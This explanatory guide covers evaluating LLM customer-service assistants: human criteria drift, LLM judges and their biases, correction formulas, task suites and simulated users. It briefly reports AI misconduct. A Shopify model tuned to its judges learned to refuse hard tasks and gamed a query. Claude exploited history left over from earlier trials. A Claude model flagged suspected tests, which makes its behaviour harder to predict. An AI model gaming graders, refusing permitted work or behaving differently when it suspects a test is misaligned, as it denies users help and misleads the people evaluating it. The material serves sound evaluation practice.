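Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria for judging outputs before judging some of them. They also doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, since participants were adapting them to the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing what a legal standard means.

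The study supports the first claim better than the second. Experienced people revised their criteria in their first session on an unfamiliar task, but nobody graded for more than 40 minutes, so the study can't show what happens after a month of grading. Shankar and colleagues also mention teachers, who often revise a marking scheme as they discover common errors. That comparison suggests drift may slow down, since a teacher who sets the same exam every year probably makes fewer changes each time.

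The usual practical answer is to put one person in charge. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), from the consultant Hamel Husain's website, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" over quality. For a support assistant, this could be the director of customer service. The expert can consult others but has the final say, which prevents conflicting grades and long arguments. Larger organisations may need several graders, and should then measure their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. In a blog summary of Husain's method by the software developer Willison (2024), the expert decides whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, yes or no, and writes a critique explaining why.

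Relying on a single expert avoids disagreement between people, but that expert may still judge the same case differently the second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this kind of consistency directly. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. One idea, written by a person, appeared in both rounds, and the participants did not know it would be repeated. Their overall scores for that idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect repeatability. On the 0-to-10 scale, one person's score had to move by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded the noise. But the weight participants gave to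 qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable.

Their priorities had settled, but they still applied them inconsistently. Early research ideas are harder to judge than refund replies, and two rounds are too few to reveal the effect of practice, so the shop's expert might well be more consistent. The study also shows that relying on one round of grades can mislead a team. Zhang and colleagues tuned a system for selecting research ideas so that it matched the first round of scores. Its selections seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people scored the repeated idea.

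Whether one expert is enough also depends on the criterion. The shop's director has the authority to decide that a refund after 13 months is a mistake, but she can't decide for customers whether a reply is clear. If she finds a reply clear and a third of them don't, her grades will be consistent but wrong for those customers.

So the shop can start testing before all its criteria are settled. It can add rules from its policy, such as the $100 limit, to the tests before the assistant writes any replies. For clarity and tone, the expert can read some replies first, write down the criteria, and keep them fixed while she compares two versions of the assistant. hamel.dev's *evals faq* recommends spending 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, and the expert can use these reviews to revise her criteria. After each revision, she has to grade the earlier replies again.

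She can also repeat items, as the Duke study did, by mixing the same 50 old replies into her grading every few months. If she passes 40 of them in March and 45 in June, her standards have loosened, and the assistant's pass rate could rise by ten points even if its replies haven't improved.

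## How far can a language model be trusted to grade the outputs?

The kitchen shop's expert can read a few dozen conversations an hour, but the assistant may have thousands a day. An LLM judge could grade all of them, but its verdicts are also the output of a language model, so the shop needs evidence that they match the expert's before relying on them.

### Building a judge and checking it

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide on Husain's website, shows how to build a judge from one expert's pass-or-fail verdicts and critiques. The expert grades about 30 examples, then keeps going until new examples stop revealing new kinds of failure. The developers fix any obvious faults in the application before writing the judge's prompt.

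The guide's example is a feature at the software company Honeycomb that turns a plain-language question into a data query. The judge's prompt describes the query language, gives guidelines, and includes three past queries with the expert's critiques and verdicts. In one of them, a user asked for the slowest trace, and the expert failed the query because it returned only the longest duration. The judge has to write a critique before giving a verdict. After three rounds of revision, its verdicts matched the expert's more than 90% of the time. While reading the judge's critiques, the expert also realised he had been inconsistent about some edge cases.

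A prompt for the shop's judge would contain the refund policy, the criteria, some graded replies with critiques, and the trace to grade. It has to include all the information the expert had. Without the order record, for example, the judge can't determine whether a refund was due.

Developers need three separate groups of labelled conversations. A few go into the prompt as examples. They use a second group to revise the wording, so agreement on that group will look better than it really is. The third group stays out of sight until the prompt is final. Here is how the shop's judge might do on 200 such held-out conversations:

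| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert passes** | 152 | 8 |
| **Expert fails** | 12 | 28 |

The judge and the expert agree on 180 of the 200 replies, or 90%. But a judge that passed every reply would agree with the expert on the 160 good ones, or 80%, and this judge passes 12 of the 40 bad ones. Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge better than raw agreement does. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes (152/160 = 95%), and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails (28/40 = 70%). Raw agreement was a fair summary at Honeycomb, where about half the queries were bad.

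The human labels should cover the quality the team cares about. According to Dropbox's *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, the company had people review sampled chats on five dimensions, including how well the answer followed the user's intent, before it trusted its judges.

Developers can find some faults before an expert grades anything. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened five language models that graded replies from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing scores, scores outside the scale, and verdicts that no other judge supported. The checks exposed coaching replies that had been cut short, and one judge that reported invented facts in replies where the others found none. However, judges can agree because they share a mistake, and no dental expert had yet graded the replies.

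### How Shopify improved its judge

The e-commerce company Shopify has an assistant called Sidekick, which helps merchants run their online shops. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, based on a 2025 conference talk, describes how the company sampled real conversations and had at least three product experts label each one on several criteria. Its first language-model judges agreed with the experts barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.02. Repeated changes to the prompts raised this to 0.61, compared with 0.69 among the experts themselves.

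Shopify then tests whether a judge can pass as one of the experts. For each conversation, it randomly replaces a judge with a person, and it trusts the judge once it is hard to tell which groups contain one. The test is less demanding if the experts often disagree, because a mediocre judge will then be hard to spot.

A judge can agree with human graders more than they agree with each other, although the company treats agreement between people as the upper limit. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested judges on 200 answers to technical questions. Human graders had a kappa of 0.56, and the best judge reached 0.62. This can happen when researchers compare a judge with several people's combined verdict, which is more consistent than any one person's. On another dataset, the best judge reached 0.75, below the human figure of 0.92.

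Toloka, which supplies human labelling to Shopify, reports a later improvement in the judge for the Sidekick skill that sorts a merchant's customers into groups. The judge's accuracy, averaged across the classes of verdict, rose from 75% to 89% in a month, with changes only to the prompt. Toloka's staff graded the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. Both companies are describing their own work, and neither reports how many conversations these figures are based on.

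### A test of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of judges so far. It covers about 541,000 verdicts, collected in March and April 2026 from 21 models run at a temperature of zero. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded pairs of answers from three benchmarks: MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the answer they preferred; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

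On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was smaller on JudgeBench (23.7 points) and RewardBench (10.2 points).

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but chance can't explain all of it. If two labels are equally common, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of:

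(0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.70

With three equally common labels, kappa would be higher still, about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If people call a quarter of the pairs ties and a judge never does, 85% agreement on the rest corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. To interpret a claim of "85% agreement", readers need to know which cases it covers and how common each verdict was.

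A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all three benchmarks. Ranks varied partly because scores on MT-Bench were close together, so small differences could move a judge several places. Kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

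### Judges that favour a position or a longer reply

Position bias is a tendency to choose the reply shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first reply half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

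Those last two judges also gave very consistent verdicts when the same test was repeated. On a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, the highest of any judge tested for consistency. A judge that always picked the first reply would score 1, so repeating the same test can't reveal position bias, but swapping the order of the replies can.

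Even strong models err when grading, with GPT-5.4 off by 8.3 points and DeepSeek V3.2 by 9.4. The order of the answers also tended to matter more when they were harder to judge. When Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for consistency, swapping the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

To avoid position bias, the shop can show its judge each pair of replies in both orders and record a tie when the verdict changes. It can also have the judge grade each reply separately, as DeShong and colleagues did, though the two replies often get the same grade.

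Verbosity bias is a tendency to prefer longer replies whatever their quality. Earlier studies had found large effects, but Norman and colleagues found a much smaller one, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. Their result comes from a single prompt for comparing pairs, and they caution against concluding that the problem is solved.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by padding replies with harmless generic text. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and still about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models. This measure is not on the same scale as a correlation. A correlation describes the pairs in a benchmark, while padding shows what happens when someone makes a reply longer without improving it. The padding result matters more to a team whose new system prompt has made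 the assistant wordier.

Developers can also correct biases after the judge has run. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) uses human preferences to adjust a judge's confidence within groups of cases, such as those where one answer is longer. On five benchmarks, this reduced bias and made the judge's predictions more accurate. The method needs human labels for cases representative of those the judge will grade.

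### Judges that favour their own replies

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own replies, and family bias is its tendency to favour replies from related models. Both are hard to measure because the favoured replies may actually be better. Researchers can account for this by having other judges grade the same replies.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models rank medical answers that included their own, and every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The effect also appeared when judges were not told the source of each answer. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found mixed results. Compared with the other judges, a Gemma model favoured its own family by 3.8% and a Llama model by 2.6%, while a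 Qwen model was 2.8% harsher on its own family.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. When the judges were not told who had made each selection, they no longer favoured their own. They scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

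These results suggest that much of a judge's self-preference comes from familiar-sounding text and from labels. The shop can easily remove the labels, but it can't remove style from a customer service reply. The risk is greatest when the shop compares assistants built on two suppliers' models and the judge is from the same family as one of them. A judge from a third family avoids the obvious conflict. If both versions use the same model and differ only in their system prompts, self-preference should affect them about equally.

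### Running the judge again, or replacing it

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of replies 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. This rate was no more than about 4% to 6% for half the questions, but it exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of them. Setting the temperature to zero cut the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

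A single run matched the majority verdict from 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. The study covers only 29 questions, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs in which both replies were good, so verdicts would probably vary less on ordinary replies. When the judges scored the replies separately, the average difference was less than 0.4 points out of 10, so a judge that has to name a winner will do so even when it gives the two replies nearly equal scores.

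Taking a majority vote reduces random variation but leaves bias in place. It also helps less than simple probability would suggest. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of cases. If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 80%. Yang and colleagues found that repeated runs of Qwen3 judges were close to that extreme, with error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one dataset. Asking the smallest Qwen3 model five times instead of once raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

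Replacing the judge can change scores even when the replies stay the same. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Only two of the 18 upgrades from one model to the next produced a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one dataset but made no real difference on another. The shop therefore has to check a new judge against the expert's labels and regrade the old replies, as it does after a change of criteria.

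### Correcting the pass rate

If the shop knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the overall pass rate. Let θ be the share of replies that are truly good, taking the expert's verdict as the truth. The judge passes most of the good replies and some of the bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

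p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the shop's judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, grades 1,000 new replies and passes 80% of them. The corrected rate is:

(0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 76.9%

The judge passes about 731 of the 769 good replies and about 69 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 800.

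The correction can also raise the estimate. This judge overstates the share of good replies when the true share is below about 86%, and understates it above that. If 95% of the replies were good, the judge would rate about 92% as good.

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For the shop, which estimated those rates from 200 labelled conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 84%. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of replies, the interval would narrow only to about 70% to 83%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small labelled set.

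If the shop saved the expert's time by having her label only replies that the judge had failed, the estimate would be invalid. Every bad reply in that sample would be one the judge had caught, so specificity would appear to be 100%. The formula is also unsuitable for settling cases in which more than one verdict is reasonable, because it counts the expert's choice as correct.

### An improvement that isn't real

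The correction becomes risky when the shop compares two versions of its assistant. Say that 70% of replies are good in both versions, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. The old version's bad replies are clumsy, so the judge catches 80% of them. The new version's bad replies are fluent and confident, and it catches only 60%. The judge reports:

Old version: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%

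New version: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5%

The new version seems to be six points better, although customers are no better off. If the developers measured the judge's error rates on the old version and used them to correct both scores, the old version's corrected rate would be 70%, which is right, but the new version's would be (0.785 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 78%. The correction would increase the false gain from six points to eight.

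In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (May 2026), Fiedler warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one version of an application and reusing them to correct its scores on later versions. Teams do this because labelling conversations for every version is expensive. Lee and colleagues had shown that the correction formula still works when the share of good replies changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler points out that those rates can differ from model to model, and that the formula magnifies the resulting error. The magnification is greater for worse judges because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J.

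Fiedler demonstrated the problem on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B when scored against the answer key. Mistral Large, the judge, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
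| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two methods put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but produced an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead.

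PPI++ starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge only to adjust them. In the shop's labelled set, the expert passed 80% of replies and the judge passed 82%. On the 1,000 new replies the judge passed 80%, two points fewer. The method moves the expert's figure by part of that difference, with a weight that depends on how informative the judge is. Here the weight is about 0.7:

0.80 + 0.7 × (0.80 − 0.82) ≈ 78.6%

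If the judge is poor, the weight approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the expert's verdicts. The expert's labels must come from the version under test and from conversations similar to those in the new data. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind become biased when the share of good replies in the labelled set differs from the share in the new data.

The biology case is extreme because the judge was poor. In mathematics the judge was better and its error rates for the two models did not clearly differ, but the shared correction still produced a difference of 8.9 points between models that were almost equal. Fiedler therefore recommends checking J separately for each version, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between versions.

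Developers can create such differences by tuning an assistant to score well with its judge. When Shopify used its judges to train a model, the model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. When asked to find customers whose account status was "enabled", it searched for customers with a tag containing that word. Shopify had to update both its judges and its code checks to catch these behaviours. A team that keeps whichever prompt its judge scores highest is doing the same thing more slowly, and some of the bad replies that remain will be ones the judge can't recognise.

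### When a judge is worth using

Judges are cheap and fast. If each of the shop's conversations takes 5,000 tokens to read, grading 1,000 of them costs about $25 with Claude Opus 4.6 or $3 with Kimi K2.5, at the April 2026 input prices that Norman and colleagues list. Verdicts add a little to the cost, and long critiques add more. An expert who needs three minutes per conversation would take 50 hours. Kimi was a weaker judge, with a kappa of 0.72 on JudgeBench against 0.88 for Opus, but its position bias was just as small.

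The expert can also use the judge to choose which replies to read. In the shop's example, the judge fails 200 of the 1,000 new replies, and about 162 of those are truly bad. An expert who read 200 replies at random would find only about 46 bad ones. For this purpose the judge has to catch the failures that matter most, but its pass rate doesn't have to be accurate. The expert still needs to read some of the 800 replies the judge passed, because about 69 of those are bad.

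A judge gives a more precise pass rate than the expert alone only if it is accurate enough. If the shop's 200 labelled conversations were a random sample of the replies it wanted to assess, the expert's verdicts alone would give an interval of about 74% to 86%. That is narrower than the 69% to 84% from the corrected judge, so the shop would have done better without the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when this reverses. With enough labels and unlimited replies to grade, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies needs to be right about 85% of the time if half the replies are good, and about 89% of the time if 80% are good. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met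 it.

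## How do teams test an application before release?

Before customers use the kitchen shop's assistant, its developers have to decide which requests to test it on, what counts as success, and how good the results must be.

### Reading traces before choosing metrics

Many teams start by picking metrics. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend error analysis instead, which means reading traces and sorting the failures found in them. (Shankar also led the study of criteria drift.)

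The assistant has no customers yet, so the shop's staff play customers for a week, using a copy of the order database. The director of customer service then reads about 100 varied traces and writes a plain note about each problem. She reads at least the first 30 without help, because a model's early guesses could bias her, according to *AI Evals*, a longer guide by the same two people. After that, a model can search the remaining traces for similar failures, and she accepts or rejects each suggestion. She stops when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure. Then she groups her notes and counts them:

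| Failure | Traces |
|---|---|
| Refused a late return without asking whether the item was faulty | 14 |
| Said an order had shipped but gave no tracking link | 9 |
| Asked for an order number the customer had already given | 6 |
| Promised a refund after the payment had failed | 4 |
| Split a refund of more than $100 into two smaller ones | 1 |

The one split refund may be worse than all six repeated questions, so severity matters as well as frequency. The tracking links are missing because the assistant has no tool for looking them up, not because of a fault in the model. *AI Evals* still advises recording such problems, since they make the product less useful.

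Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, because one early mistake can cause several later ones. This saves time but undercounts failures that happen late in a conversation. In the 14 traces where the assistant refused the return, nobody found out whether it would have handled the refund properly.

The argument for doing this before choosing metrics is that a ready-made score may have little to do with what goes wrong. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, also from Husain's website, describes teams that celebrated a 10% rise in a "helpfulness score" while users still struggled with basic tasks. This is a consultant's anecdote, but the shop's groundedness check was misleading in a similar way.

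### Turning a failure into a task

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds, but early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. Suppose the shop runs 40 tasks once each, and about 70% pass. The difference between two equally good versions would usually stay within:

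1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.20

or 20 percentage points. Five trials of each task reduce this to about 9 points. That is precise enough to detect a change that fixes half the failures, but not a drop as small as Claude Code's 3%.

The most common failure in the director's table could become this task:

```yaml
task: late-return-faulty-kettle
customer:
  goal: return the kettle from order 4417 for a refund
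  knows: the kettle has stopped heating
  mentions_fault: only if asked what is wrong
records:
  order_4417: one kettle, $45, delivered 36 days ago
graders:
  state_check: one $45 refund on order 4417, no other changes
  rubric: the reply explains that faulty goods are covered for a year
  max_turns: 10
trials: 5
```

Code checks the payment records and counts the turns. The limit on turns catches an assistant that needs a dozen questions to reach the right answer. An LLM judge, which the developers have already compared with the director's verdicts, applies the rubric item.

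The developers also write a reference solution, which should pass every grader. In this example, the assistant asks what is wrong, looks up the order, refunds $45 and explains the rule. If it fails any grader, the task or a grader is faulty. They can also run the graders on a polite refusal to confirm that it fails.

The task doesn't require a particular sequence of tool calls. Anthropic found that tests requiring one were too brittle, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide from Google, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend checking single actions in simple cases, such as whether an agent searches the web when someone asks about the weather. For complex tasks, they also prefer to check outcomes. The shop should still check any step that its policy requires, such as verifying a customer's identity, even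 when the refund is correct.

Some tasks must test that the assistant does *not* act. If every task ended in a refund, an assistant that refunded everyone would pass the state checks. The kettle task therefore needs a counterpart in which the kettle works and the customer just dislikes the colour, so the assistant should not issue a refund. In another task, a customer returns a faulty $150 mixer, and the assistant should hand the case to staff without paying anything. Anthropic took the same approach when it tested web search in its Claude chatbot. It included questions that required a search, such as one about the weather, and questions that did not, such as who founded Apple. Anthropic revised both the prompts and the tests many times to find the right balance between searching too often and too rarely.

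Each trial has to start from a fresh copy of the records. Otherwise, a kettle refunded in the first trial will already be marked as refunded in the second. Leftover data can also help an agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials.

### Capability suites, regression suites and the release threshold

A suite is a collection of tasks. A capability suite contains tasks that the assistant often fails, such as handling an order with one faulty item, one missing item and one the customer no longer wants. Its pass rate should start low so that the developers have something to improve. A regression suite contains tasks the assistant already handles, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%. Once the assistant reliably passes a capability task, the developers can move it to the regression suite.

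The regression suite is the natural place for a release threshold, but requiring every trial to pass would be too strict. If an assistant passes each trial 98% of the time, the chance that it passes all five trials of 40 tasks is:

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

The shop would reject almost every release, even if nothing had changed. Mullen and Gunderman advise tracking pass rates over larger batches rather than blocking a change because of a single noisy run. *AI Evals* suggests reporting separate pass rates for failures that should block a release and failures the team can tolerate. The shop could allow no improper payments and require 95% of its other trials to pass.

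Even 50 independent trials without an improper payment would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. The shop's code already checks each refund against the $100 limit, and it should therefore also add up all the refunds on the same order.

### When a model plays the customer

In the kettle task, a second language model, called a simulated user, usually answers when the assistant asks what is wrong. It receives the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, and instructions to stay in character. The harness passes messages between the two models until the simulated user ends the conversation or the assistant reaches the turn limit.

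Simulated users also make mistakes. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a Qwen3 model with an ordinary prompt failed to play the customer correctly in 137 of 500 conversations. About half of the errors were "goal drift", such as skipping a step or doing things in the wrong order. A more elaborate method reduced the number of failed conversations to 34. Without a check for such errors, the shop would blame its assistant when the simulated customer forgot to ask for a refund. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, checks for conversations that the simulated user has spoiled, for example by hanging up while giving the agent important information.

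These errors can also be rare. Shi and colleagues had two customer service experts check 194 conversations from their simulated bank, and only four contained a customer error serious enough to prevent success.

A simulated user can follow its instructions and still behave unlike a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models, all playing customers in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. A shop that required a 75% success rate could therefore approve an assistant that would fail the same test with people.

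The simulated customers were more cooperative than people. Of GPT-4o's turns, 1.0% were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's turns. The models also tended to give details sooner and to change approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas a person might complain.

Simulated users don't always make a task easier, though. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 retail tasks by how often GPT-4o had completed them in five simulated runs. With human participants in the United States, GPT-4o completed 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had never completed in simulation, but only 39.0% at those it had completed 60% of the time. Some difference between the simulated and human results is to be expected, because with only five runs per task, luck could affect how the tasks were sorted.

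In a separate comparison on all 115 retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. If the shop changes its simulator, it has to retest the old assistant with the new simulator before comparing the two assistants.

The gap between simulated and real results was wider for American participants who spoke African American Vernacular English than for those who spoke Standard American English. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the first group and 50.6% with the second. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people, where the user was more often the cause. Developers who read only simulated failures may therefore see too few misunderstandings.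 However, the participants were acting out written instructions and may have made mistakes they wouldn't make with a problem of their own.

Making a simulated customer sound more human doesn't necessarily make test results closer to those with real people. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared simulated conversations with recorded human ones, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without any added personality, the agent's success rate differed from the human result by 21 percentage points. One method of adding personalities made the simulator much harder to distinguish from a person but widened the gap to 34 points. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method reduced the gap to 12 points.

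Simulation is still useful because it is fast, repeatable and can be cheap. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 100 valid conversations cost $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer and $0.11 with its own small model, although only 46.2% of the small model's conversations were valid. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. The shop could ask people outside the project to attempt 20 of its 40 tasks.

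### Generating test requests

Developers can also use a model to write the requests. If they simply ask for test questions, they tend to get generic and repetitive ones. *AI Evals* recommends first listing the ways in which requests differ, then combining them. The shop might use three:

- the reason for the return: unwanted, faulty and the customer says so, or faulty but the customer doesn't say so
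- the time since delivery: up to 30 days, 31 days to a year, or more than a year
- the price: up to $100, or more than $100

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, and the refund policy determines the right decision for each. A model then turns each combination into a message. For instance, the combination of a cheap item, an unmentioned fault, and delivery between 31 days and a year ago could become "My kettle came 36 days ago. Can I still return it?"

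Such a generated set can reveal a problem, but its pass rate doesn't predict the pass rate with customers, because it doesn't measure how common the problem is among them. Suppose the assistant fails all six combinations with an unmentioned fault and passes the other twelve, for a score of 67%. If 5% of customers leave a fault unmentioned, the assistant will serve 95% of customers correctly. If 40% do, it will serve only 60% correctly.

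*AI Evals* adds that generated requests can be unrealistic for specialised documents, less common languages and dialects, and user groups that models represent poorly. It advises extra caution in medicine and law, where missing a subtle case can do serious harm.

Generating ordinary test requests may also reveal few failures. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, tested this on content moderation, using fixed rules to decide whether a model's response was wrong. Only 3.1% of ordinary generated inputs exposed a failure. The figure was 49.7% when they asked for inputs that would make the model fail, and 63.5% when they used their tool to find cases that the current prompt left ambiguous. Testing difficult cases is an efficient way to find faults, but their failure rate is even less useful for predicting what customers will experience.

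### When the test is wrong

A trial can fail because the test is flawed. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that one grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed these flaws and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, so the flaws may not account for the whole 53-point rise.

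METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found a different fault in its own tests. Some tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models such as Claude that followed the instruction lost credit, while models that ignored the target did better. The shop would make the same error if it told the assistant to reply in at most 100 words and then failed a reply of exactly 100.

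Developers usually have to read traces to find these faults. Anthropic recommends reading them before trusting a score. It also considers a task more likely to be broken than too hard if the strongest models fail it in every trial. Faults that let bad work pass are harder to notice, because few people investigate a passing result.

Customers' opinions can help, but they don't establish what the right outcome was. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures to be successful. They judged 33% of the conversations it marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements probably arose because the check was too strict, while in others the participant may not have noticed that the agent changed the wrong record.

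### When a good score becomes less informative

Once an assistant passes every test in a suite, the suite can still reveal regressions but can't show further improvement. The code review company Qodo was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 at first because its tests asked for code in a single attempt and so missed gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built tests that showed those gains more clearly. High scores are also harder to interpret, because a rise from 96% to 98% looks small but halves the failure rate.

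When a test always passes, *AI Evals* recommends making it harder, running it less often or retiring it, depending on its cost and how serious the failure it checks for would be. The shop can keep a cheap check for improper payments even if it always passes.

A score can also rise because the developers have tuned the assistant to the tests. Suppose they try 20 system prompts on 40 tasks, and the assistant has an 80% chance of passing each task whichever prompt it uses. The prompts are equally good, but the best score will be about 91% on average, through luck alone. If the developers keep choosing the highest-scoring prompt, they may also add instructions that help only with the kettles in those tasks. Mullen and Gunderman suggest letting a model rewrite the system prompt until a failing test passes, using the other tests to catch regressions. This makes it easy to try hundreds of prompts.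 The shop needs held-out tasks to get a fair estimate, as it did for its judge.

A model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a possible test. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 flagged possible tests in its output more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. This matters to ordinary developers because Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

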